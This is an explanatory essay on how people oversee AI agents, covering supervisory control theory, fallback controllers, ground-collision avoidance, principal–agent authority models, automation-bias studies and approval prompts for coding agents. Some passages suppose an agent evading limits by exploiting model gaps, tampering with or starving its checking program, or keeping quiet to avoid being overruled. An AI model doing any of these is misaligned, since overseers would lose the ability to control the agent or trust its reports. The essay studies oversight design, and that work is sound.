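Suppose the cold room can hold two pallets and every order is for one. Three kinds of event matter: the agent orders a pallet, a supplier delivers one, or a customer buys one. The supervisor can block orders but not deliveries or sales. The rule is that the room must never contain more than two pallets.

A supervisor that waits until a delivery is about to break this rule will fail, because it cannot block deliveries. Once two pallets are in store and a third is on order, the rule has not yet been broken, but the supervisor can no longer protect it.

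Ramadge and Wonham's condition for an enforceable rule generalises this. Let *L* be the set of all histories that the process could produce, where a history is a finite sequence of events from the start. Let *K* be the histories that the rule permits, K̄ the set *K* together with every beginning of a history in *K*, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. The rule is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ K̄.

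The left-hand side contains every history that the process could produce by adding one uncontrollable event to a permitted history. The condition requires all of these histories to be permitted too. The theorem in Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) is that a supervisor can confine the process to exactly the histories in a non-empty *K* if and only if *K* is controllable and contains every beginning of each of its histories. A rule of the form "this must never happen" always meets the second requirement.

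A supervisor cannot block an uncontrollable event, so it cannot enforce a rule that such an event can break. If no uncontrollable event can break the rule, the supervisor can enforce it by blocking each controllable event that would break it.

The cold-room rule fails the test because it permits the history "order, order, delivery, delivery, order", which leaves two pallets in store and one on the way. A further delivery is then possible and would break the rule.

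When a supervisor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it may still be able to enforce a stricter version that allows only some of the histories the rule permits. Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a single largest controllable set of permitted histories, because combining controllable sets produces another controllable set. A supervisor that enforces this largest set upholds the rule while blocking as little as possible.

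For the cold room, the largest enforceable part is that stock plus outstanding orders must never exceed two. If the total reached three, a run of deliveries without a sale would put three pallets in store. The supervisor can keep the total at two or less by blocking orders, because only an order raises it. A delivery leaves the total unchanged, and a sale lowers it.

| Event | In store | On order | Total | May the agent order again? |
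|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Order | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Order | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Sale | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Order | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |

In the third row, the supervisor blocks further orders although the cold room is empty. Any looser policy would depend on a sale that nobody can guarantee, though the agent's developers may find this one overcautious. The supervisor also needs memory, because a program that examines each order on its own, such as a cap on order size, cannot enforce even this simple rule.

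Ramadge and Wonham describe a similar case in which two machines feed parts into a small buffer. Once a machine has started on a part, the supervisor cannot stop it from passing the part on. So the supervisor lets a machine start only when there are more empty slots in the buffer than machines already at work.

### What blocking leaves undone

A supervisor that blocks every order also keeps the cold room from overflowing, but it ruins the business. To exclude such solutions, Ramadge and Wonham look for the most permissive supervisor, and in many problems they also require that the process can always go on to complete a task. Even then, the process may never complete one.

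The manager may also want at least one pallet in store at all times. The supervisor can't guarantee this by blocking orders, because it can't stop a customer from buying the last pallet. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), the theory's founders chose the word "supervisor" to distinguish a device that prevents events from an ordinary controller, which brings them about. Engineers can model forced actions within the theory, but then the supervisor has to place some orders itself.

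Blocking can therefore protect the manager against some of the things she fears, but keeping customers supplied with little waste still depends on how well the agent orders. Even an excellent supervisor can only limit the damage a poor agent does, so the principal still cannot count on getting the outcome she wants.

### When the supervisor cannot see everything

So far the supervisor has received a message about every event. Suppose it now receives messages about orders and deliveries but not sales, perhaps because the tills run on a different system. After two orders and two deliveries, the cold room may be full, or customers may have emptied it. A third order is safe if the room is empty but not if it is full. The supervisor has received the same messages in both cases, so it has to block the order in both.

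Because no later message resolves the doubt, the supervisor must keep assuming that nobody has bought anything, and it can only ever allow two orders. If a worker counts the pallets every evening and enters the number, the supervisor can allow new orders the next day, up to two minus the pallets counted and the orders outstanding. This simple count gives the agent back most of its freedom without loosening the rule.

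Ramadge and Wonham call the added condition observability. If two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor, the rule must not permit a possible next event after one and forbid it after the other. A supervisor with incomplete information can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is both controllable and observable.

In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles travel on a one-way track of four sections and must never be in the same section. The supervisor cannot detect one of the crossings between sections. The supervisor they compute holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section, far longer than would be necessary for safety if it could track the first vehicle's position.

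When a supervisor has incomplete information, there may also be no single best choice of which actions to block. Suppose the cold room has one free place, and a fish buyer and a meat buyer may each phone in one order. The supervisor can disconnect either phone beforehand but has no record of calls, so it can leave only one connected. Neither choice permits everything that the other does, and the rule about pallets doesn't determine which is better, so somebody has to decide between fish and meat.

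Imperfect observation also makes the computation harder. With full information, the time needed to find the largest enforceable part grows only moderately with the size of the model, but *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the problem is intractable in general when the supervisor's observations are imperfect. The models also grow quickly. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states, as does a warehouse with ten products at five stock levels. Engineers keep such problems manageable by dividing them up. In an extended version of the buffer example, a single supervisor for the whole factory needs 96 states, while a few small counters running side by side do the same job.

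### Falling back on a simpler controller

A supervisor that blocks an order doesn't need to do anything else, because an order not placed does no immediate harm. But a moving aircraft or vehicle needs constant steering, so a supervisor that rejects a command must have another to replace it.

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, high-performance controller runs most of the time and a simple controller that engineers have verified can take over. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

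*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast sorting program may contain undiscovered errors, so a small verified program lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list and usually gets it fast.

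A finished list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the command were carried out, which is easier to determine. If the command might make recovery impossible, the monitor rejects it. Otherwise, the monitor allows it, even though it may not be the right one. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight-control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

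The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, which is usually well before anything has visibly gone wrong. For example, suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its fallback controller takes 0.5 seconds to take effect and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle covers *vt* = 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and *v*²/2*a* = 400/10 = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop.

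If the monitor hands over to the simple controller at 40 metres, the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even if the controller works correctly. If the monitor checks the distance only once a second, it must hand over at any reading below 70 metres, because the vehicle may travel another 20 metres before the next check. A vehicle that cannot stop in time is much like a warehouse with too many pallets on order, in that the harm has not happened yet but nothing the supervisor controls can prevent it.

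The 50 metres also depend on the braking force. On a wet road that halves this force, the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still hands over at 50 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Even complete verification of the braking software would not reveal the mistake, which is in the designers' assumption about the road.

According to Sha, engineers have to prove that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two. They also have to prove that the simple controller will run in time and will work properly despite every fault that the designers have assumed possible. A design would fail the first requirement if an ordering agent could edit the checking program, and it would fail the timing requirement if the agent could use up the computing time that the program needs, however well the program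 is written.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The complex controller can also be a person. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, Lockheed Martin's page about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA.

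The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It activates automatically, but the pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts seem to be several years old. The Air Force still uses the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians servicing its components in March 2026.

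In some of these cases, the system almost certainly prevented a crash. In one, a student pilot had lost consciousness and the aircraft was diving towards the ground when the system levelled it. But a count of rescues leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it interfered for no reason, so it is not a success rate. The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes, but this figure describes its capability, not how often it has succeeded in service.

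Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration on bringing the technology to small civil aircraft, explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots often ignore or switch off safety systems that give too many needless warnings. The system therefore has to wait as long as it safely can before taking over. A fighter can wait until it is very close to the ground because it can pull up hard. Civil autopilots usually stay below twice the force of gravity, so they need more room to pull up.

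Even here the guarantee is incomplete. LeClair and colleagues distinguish crashes the system isn't designed to prevent, such as those with the landing gear down if the system is off in that state, from crashes it tries and fails to prevent. The system may also cause a crash, because an error in the terrain map or the predicted path can make it swerve to avoid ground that isn't there. They judge the system by the ratio of collision risk with it to collision risk without it, which must be below one. Their proposed limits are one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 flight hours and, away from airports, one dangerous false activation per 100,000 hours.

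It is hard to show that a system meets such limits. The civil prototype flew for 61.3 hours. At the second of these rates, about 0.0006 dangerous false activations would be expected in that time, so a flight test without any is almost no evidence that the system meets the limit. The prototype avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also revealed serious flaws in its software. LeClair and colleagues conclude that only large numbers of simulated flights can establish the failure rates, even though every part of the system follows fixed rules that engineers can test one by one. The simulations rely on a model of the aircraft and the terrain.

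### How far the guarantees reach for general AI agents

Ground-collision avoidance is a favourable case. The terrain is fixed, engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the system only has to predict a short stretch of flight. A single manoeuvre gets the aircraft out of most dangerous situations. An AI agent that writes emails, negotiates with suppliers and runs software has none of these advantages. Ramadge and Wonham assume that a model of the process and a description of permitted behaviour are already available, and they say they have not dealt with the problem of obtaining that description.

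Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that limits set in advance can control only a narrow class of systems. They use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation. For such measures to suffice without a person watching, designers need a formal description of every relevant system and of every situation in which the limits must hold. Engineers have such a description for a fuel-injection pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood cite early results in control theory that controllability requires a known system and sufficient feedback. They think designers cannot set limits that reliably prevent failure if the context changes or if nobody has restricted what the system can do.

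This is persuasive as a claim about keeping a general agent from doing any harm at all, but too strong as a claim about every rule one might impose on such an agent. The theorem requires a complete list of what could happen, but it doesn't require anyone to predict or understand the agent. If every payment has to pass through one bank account, a limit at the bank holds whatever the agent is thinking, even if the agent is far cleverer than the people who set the limit.

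The list can also safely include events that never occur. The supervisor is then stricter than necessary but still enforces the rule. If a supplier might one day send the cold room a pallet that nobody ordered, the supervisor must limit stock plus outstanding orders to one until that has happened. If suppliers might send any number of unordered pallets, the rule has no enforceable part, because the cold room could overflow even if the agent never ordered anything. Designers who know little about the surroundings can thus still have a guarantee, but they must restrict the agent more to get it, and eventually the agent may have nothing left that it is allowed to do.

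A supervisor can block an email to a supplier, but whether that email would lead to an unwanted contract or a leaked price list depends on its wording and on how the supplier reads it. If the rule is that no email may ever harm the business, the supervisor may only be able to enforce it by blocking every email.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that research towards what Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) call "Safeguarded AI" could, if it succeeds, give designers the formal description they need. This research seeks reliable models of the world that support provable claims, in place of limits that engineers devise separately for each application. With a verified model of a warehouse, its suppliers and its contracts, a supervisor could let the agent send many emails that it would have to block if its model were cruder. For now, Manheim and Homewood cite with approval the view of Mitchell and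 colleagues (2025) that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems.

The reply is a strong one, probably strongest for bounded settings such as a warehouse or a power grid, where people already keep detailed records of what can happen. But a proof about a model applies to the world only if the model includes everything that matters. An aircraft's terrain map can also be wrong, but the aircraft doesn't search for the errors. An agent that gains from getting around a limit may find errors in the model, and so may an outsider who wants to exploit them. Manheim and Homewood list deliberate bypassing and gaps in the specification among the ways technical limits fail.

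A model that was complete at the time of the proof can also go out of date. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose designers assume that a driver can take over when rain blinds its sensors. That assumption may hold until the owner starts using the car to send the children to school alone. The software is unchanged and the proof is still valid for a car with a driver, but it doesn't cover this new use.

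## Whether the principal knows enough to use the authority it keeps

A program that blocks orders can stop only the kinds of orders that someone thought to forbid. For everything else, the warehouse manager has to know when to step in, and most of what she knows comes from the morning report.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who may always overrule a subordinate, the agent, but often knows too little to do so sensibly. The two have to choose one of several options, such as a salmon supplier for the coming month. At first neither knows which options are good, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. Each can make an effort to learn the value of every option. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*.

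If the principal has learned the values, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent has, it proposes its favourite and she approves. This is rational, because the agent's favourite is worth something to her on average, while an option she picked herself might be terrible. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

Here *B* is what her own favourite is worth to her. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favourite, so it measures how well their interests agree. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the time and effort she needs to know the answer with probability *E*.

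Suppose *e* is 0.9. If *E* is 0.6, then in 100 cases the principal settles 60, the agent settles 36 and nobody settles the other 4. The agent therefore settles about 38% of the 96 decisions taken. If *E* falls to 0.05, the agent settles 85.5 of the 90.5 decisions taken, or about 94%. In both situations, the principal could have overruled the agent every time. Aghion and Tirole describe the agent as gaining real authority while the principal keeps formal authority.

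| Chance that the principal knows (*E*) | Share of decisions the agent settles | Principal's payoff before the cost of learning, if *B* = £100 and *α* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38% | £85 |
| 0.3 | 68% | £74 |
| 0.05 | 94% | £65 |

Knowing less costs this principal about £20 a decision. If *α* were 0.95, it would cost her only £8, and she might well prefer to spend her time on something else. But *α* is her own estimate, and she stopped looking because it was high, so she is unlikely to find out if the agent's interests have drifted away from hers.

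Approving without knowledge also stops being rational when the agent's favourite could do serious damage. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole mention, one option would lose the principal money, and she approves nothing until the agent gives her evidence that rules it out. This works only if she can check the evidence. The manager may not know which salmon supplier is best, but she can refuse to sign until she has seen each candidate's food-safety certificate.

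### How the agent gains real authority

Overload can produce the whole shift from 38% to 94%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the cost *g* depends on the principal's total effort across all her agents. She adds effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal benefit, where *g*′ = (1 − *αe*)*B*. The right-hand side does not depend on the number of agents, so if *e* stays the same, she does the same total amount of checking for twelve agents as for one and divides it among them. A manager who reaches *E* = 0.6 with one agent reaches only 0.05 with each of twelve.

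The same formula explains why people check good agents less. When *α* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.9, raising *E* by one percentage point is worth 37 pence to the manager on a £100 decision. When *α* is 0.95, it is worth about 15 pence.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole imagine a product that will soon be obsolete, so that every day the principal spends investigating is a day of lost sales. In the warehouse, suppose an agent proposes a special offer on crab that will earn money every hour until it expires, and that *α* is 0.7. If the manager investigates, she needs two more hours on average to find the best offer, however long she has already spent. Waiting another hour costs her 70% of an hour's best earnings, but gives her roughly an even chance of gaining the missing 30% for all the hours that remain. The expected gain equals the loss when 4 hours 40 minutes are left, so with less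 time than that she should approve the offer without looking at it. If *α* is 0.9, the threshold rises to 18 hours.

Dividing oversight among several superiors can also weaken it, since each may leave the checking to the others. If the manager and the finance director both receive the morning report, they may both leave it unread.

Aghion and Tirole also discuss a superior who gets a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. She approves most of what she sees, so from outside she looks like a rubber-stamper. Unlike a rubber-stamper, she knows that the matters she lets pass are small.

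### When the subordinate is a machine

Aghion and Tirole find that a superior's ignorance has an advantage when the subordinates are human. People put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their boss not to overrule them, so a company does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded. This argument mostly doesn't apply to software. An ordering agent forecasts just as carefully after the manager cancels its cod order, so the only benefit of her knowing less is the time she saves.

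The people who work with the machine do respond to it, however. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a human employee and an AI who both look for the best option. The AI finds it with probability *r*, and the employee, who knows *r*, chooses how hard to look. With the simplest cost function in the paper, the employee's chance of finding the best option is 1 − *r* when the AI has the final say. The employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" as the AI becomes more reliable, because effort is less worthwhile.

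This can leave the organisation worse off. If the employee's interests match the organisation's, the chance that at least one of the two finds the best option is *r* + (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the chance that the AI is right. This is 84% for an AI that is right 20% of the time, but 75% for one that is right half the time, because the employee's effort falls faster than the AI improves. At 90% reliability, the figure is 91%, nearly all of it due to the AI. Giving the employee the final say keeps effort higher, provided that the employee would have chosen somewhat differently from the AI. These figures come from a particular cost function, not from measurements, but a mediocre assistant that people trust is a plausible concern.

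Even an informed principal can choose only among the options she sees, and the agent often draws up that list. If it shows the manager three salmon suppliers out of forty, she may know everything about those three and still be unable to choose any of the other 37. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. Better prompts may not restore that authority to the managers. Park compared versions of an openly available language model from before and after alignment training, in which developers fit a model to values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when business circumstances justified a change.

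### How much people notice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They gave 50 professional analysts data and an AI coding agent, and asked whether an invented farming cooperative should extend its advisory service to all farms or close it. Four steps in the analysis, such as how to measure productivity, each had two defensible answers. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

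The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, while chance would give 50%. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four steps correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's lean on the final recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance. More than half the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

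Since both answers were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts also did better work with it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. But a coin flip determined the answers to most of the questions that the analysts believed they had decided themselves, and neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected them from this.

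Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. In studies where the question has a right answer, experts seem harder to mislead. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Right advice corrected a wrong judgement less often, in 29 assessments. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and in both groups fewer than 10% of answers switched to the machine's wrong one. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*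 (2026), AI assistance made diagnoses more accurate, and adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in only 0.2% of observations.

A low rate can mean that people resist bad advice or that they seldom receive any, and these figures don't separate the two. The tumour-cell experts and the academy's participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas someone who approves an agent's proposals normally sees the proposal first. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic team suggests having agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or argue both sides. Asking first probably helps only in part, since analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

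The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. An approval screen usually also makes refusing more work than accepting, because accepting the proposal takes one click while refusing it means working out what to do instead.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

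The best evidence on routine approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show that nobody is reading. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal approves a share 1 − *E*(1 − *α*) of all proposals, where *E* is the chance that she knows the answer and *α* is the chance that she and the agent prefer the same option. She approves 97% of proposals if she always knows the answer and their preferences match 97% of the time, but also if she knows the answer one time in ten and their preferences match only 70% of the time.

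Telling these cases apart requires planting a bad request and checking whether the person refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after fifty or more requests. The 5% figure equals *E* for a manager with twelve agents. An automated classifier, a separate AI program that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

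The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. Its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

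Habit may make people more willing to delegate even when their trust in a system stays the same. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly computer science students, judged an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each video, they said whether they would refuse the AI's help on a similar task, use it and check, or delegate completely. The odds of choosing to rely more on the AI rose by about 22% with each video, after adjusting for how much people said they trusted the system. The study was not designed to explain this rise, which could reflect learning or fatigue as easily as habit. Using the AI and checking remained the most common choice, at 59%.

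A law requiring human review, or a policy requiring a person to approve every military target, determines who has formal authority but does not by itself raise *E*.

### Enough responses, and enough time to use them

A manager who notices every problem still needs a suitable response to each one. Ashby's law of requisite variety shows how the number of responses available to her limits her control. Suppose 64 kinds of disturbance can hit the warehouse and she has 8 possible responses. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes, so each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. Her 8 responses can therefore bring at most 8 disturbances to the same outcome, and covering all 64 must produce at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes. If she finds only one of them acceptable, at least 56 of the 64 kinds of disturbance will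 lead to an outcome she doesn't want.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in logarithms, with an extra term for passive buffering:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*.

In base-2 logarithms, the minimum for the warehouse is 6 − 3 = 3, or 2³ = 8 outcomes. A buffer, such as a week's stock, absorbs some disturbances before anybody has to respond. If the buffer's *K* is 2, the minimum falls to 3 − 2 = 1, or 2¹ = 2 outcomes.

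The manager is also limited by which disturbances she can tell apart. If the morning report sorts all 64 disturbances under four headings and she has one response for each heading, she uses only four of her eight responses, and the minimum number of outcomes rises to 16. Adding buttons to her screen would not help until the report used more headings.

A principal doesn't necessarily need as many responses as a clever agent has tricks. Ashby's assumption fails whenever one response deals with many disturbances at once, and people design safeguards to do this. Suspending all orders, for example, stops overspending whether the cause was a bug, a fraud or a misread sales forecast. Ashby's law applies with more force when the manager wants something specific, such as fresh fish on Friday, which no single response can deliver.

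Responding also takes time, and an emergency can occupy all the responders at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion.

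More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking fire crews, including some heading to the substation fire. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

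Waymo would not tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, but invented figures show how staffing that suits an average day can fail when every car has the same problem. Suppose that 1,500 cars each request help once an hour, at random moments, and that each answer takes a minute. Twenty-five workers could just about keep up. If all 1,500 cars request help at once, the 25 workers need an hour to answer them, and the average car stands in the road for half an hour.

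Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. A rule that makes one car safer by having it stop and wait can make a street more dangerous when hundreds of cars follow it. Stopped cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, suggests that remote workers may struggle with such blockages if they handle each car separately.

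Waymo eventually regained control by suspending the service and telling the cars to pull over, which replaced thousands of separate decisions with one. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This gives the cars authority that the remote workers had already lost because of the backlog of requests.

### Patrols, exception reports and alarms

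Principals have always had more to oversee than they could examine. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". With police patrols, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities, looking for trouble. With fire alarms, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them, and then looks into their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight because it preferred fire alarms, which take less of legislators' time and bring them the problems that voters care about.

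The warehouse manager could patrol by examining ten of the day's two hundred orders, chosen at random. If two orders a day are bad, she has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one on a given day and an 87% chance over twenty days. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a persistent fault but a poor way to prevent a single disaster, since any particular order has a 95% chance of going unexamined.

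Patrolling is also dull work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. A filter that let them pick out conversations worth reading made the job more stimulating, but they still doubted that their feedback had any effect. Eight people on one course are too few for general conclusions, but reviewers plausibly stop looking hard once they suspect that their findings change nothing.

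An exception report leaves out whatever is going to plan. Under the £5,000 approval threshold, the principal likewise doesn't see smaller orders. Like any limit on single orders, the threshold fails if the agent splits a large order in two. The principal can remedy this with little effort by checking a random sample of the small orders.

An agent also produces a kind of exception report when it stops to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops itself more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic notes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches it had drawn up (35% of cases).

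Aghion and Tirole give a reason to be careful with reports that depend on the agent's goodwill. In their model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if the boss's preferred option suits the subordinate well enough. Otherwise, the subordinate keeps quiet to avoid being overruled. A software agent might do the same if its training left it with a preference for large orders. Its reports would then be least informative when the manager most needed them, so a program that the agent cannot influence should produce the list of exceptions.

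Alarms let the principal use other people's knowledge. A chef whose turbot hasn't arrived knows before any report shows it, and will phone the warehouse without being asked. But alarms normally come after the harm, and only if somebody notices it, cares and knows whom to call. The supplier who sells the warehouse too much salmon has no reason to complain. Somebody also has to answer the alarm. During the San Francisco power cut, the surge in requests from Waymo's cars also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, and according to SFCTA, one reply to the city took almost an hour. The alarm and the routine checks failed together because the same event had overwhelmed the staff they both depended on.

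### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

Some critics consider it meaningless to have a person approve individual actions. Faas and colleagues write that a gate people pass "as a matter of routine" provides no oversight. They think an overseer should stand outside the process and be able to correct it without approving every item. The experiment with planted commands strongly supports the critics. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, the testers refused only 6. Requiring a person's approval on top of the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting everybody all day.

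Human approval may still be useful in some cases. The same users who reject 3% of single actions in Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. A plan comes up once, while there is still time to change it, and the user usually knows what the work is for. Rejecting a plan shows that the user has read it and formed a view, which is real authority in Aghion and Tirole's terms. It doesn't show that the user detected a danger, since many users may have wanted something else.

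Experienced users seem to arrive at a similar division on their own. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which users interrupted it also rose, from 5% to around 9%. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. But the study doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and their most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction, not to prevent harm.

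The warehouse manager does better to check a few orders closely than to glance at all of them. If she has an hour a day for oversight, she can give each of two hundred orders 18 seconds, or each of four orders fifteen minutes. Eighteen seconds is only long enough to see that an order exists, but in fifteen minutes she can phone a restaurant, look at a rival supplier's prices and ask what the agent left off its list, and so learn something that didn't come from the agent. Under the formula for her effort, the best four to pick are those where *B* is large and she has least reason to think that *α* is high. A first order from a new supplier may therefore deserve her time more than a bigger order from an existing one.

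Concentrating a person's attention on the important decisions works only if those decisions are identified correctly. Someone who sees only what a classifier flags will never see the tenth of dangerous actions it misses, and a list of important decisions written last year won't include dangers that have appeared since. The approach also suits some jobs better than others. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, but nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Mistakes are harder to undo in a warehouse, which can't return fish that has spent three days in a lorry.

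The manager will have to spend part of her hour reading some orders that nobody flagged, even though nearly all of them will be fine. Reading them is her only way to check the sorting, and it gives her some of the little practice she still gets at a job she may suddenly have to take back.

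## Stopping the agent and taking over its work

The warehouse manager's switch suspends all ordering, and pressing it takes about a second. To press it at the right moment, she has to notice that something is wrong and decide that it is serious. Afterwards she has to cancel or return whatever the agent bought by mistake and find another way to get the restaurants their fish by morning. Stopping an agent and taking over its work therefore involves five steps: detecting the trouble, deciding to intervene, halting the agent, undoing what it did, and continuing the work by other means.

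### How much harm gets through before the halt

If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total before it stops is

exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt).

Suppose a large company's purchasing agent starts committing $10,000 a minute to goods nobody wants. The staff take 10 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to decide to stop it, and the switch takes 35 seconds to work. By then the agent has committed $10,000 × (10 + 5 + 35/60), or about $156,000.

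| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Halt | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 min | 5 min | 35 s | $156,000 |
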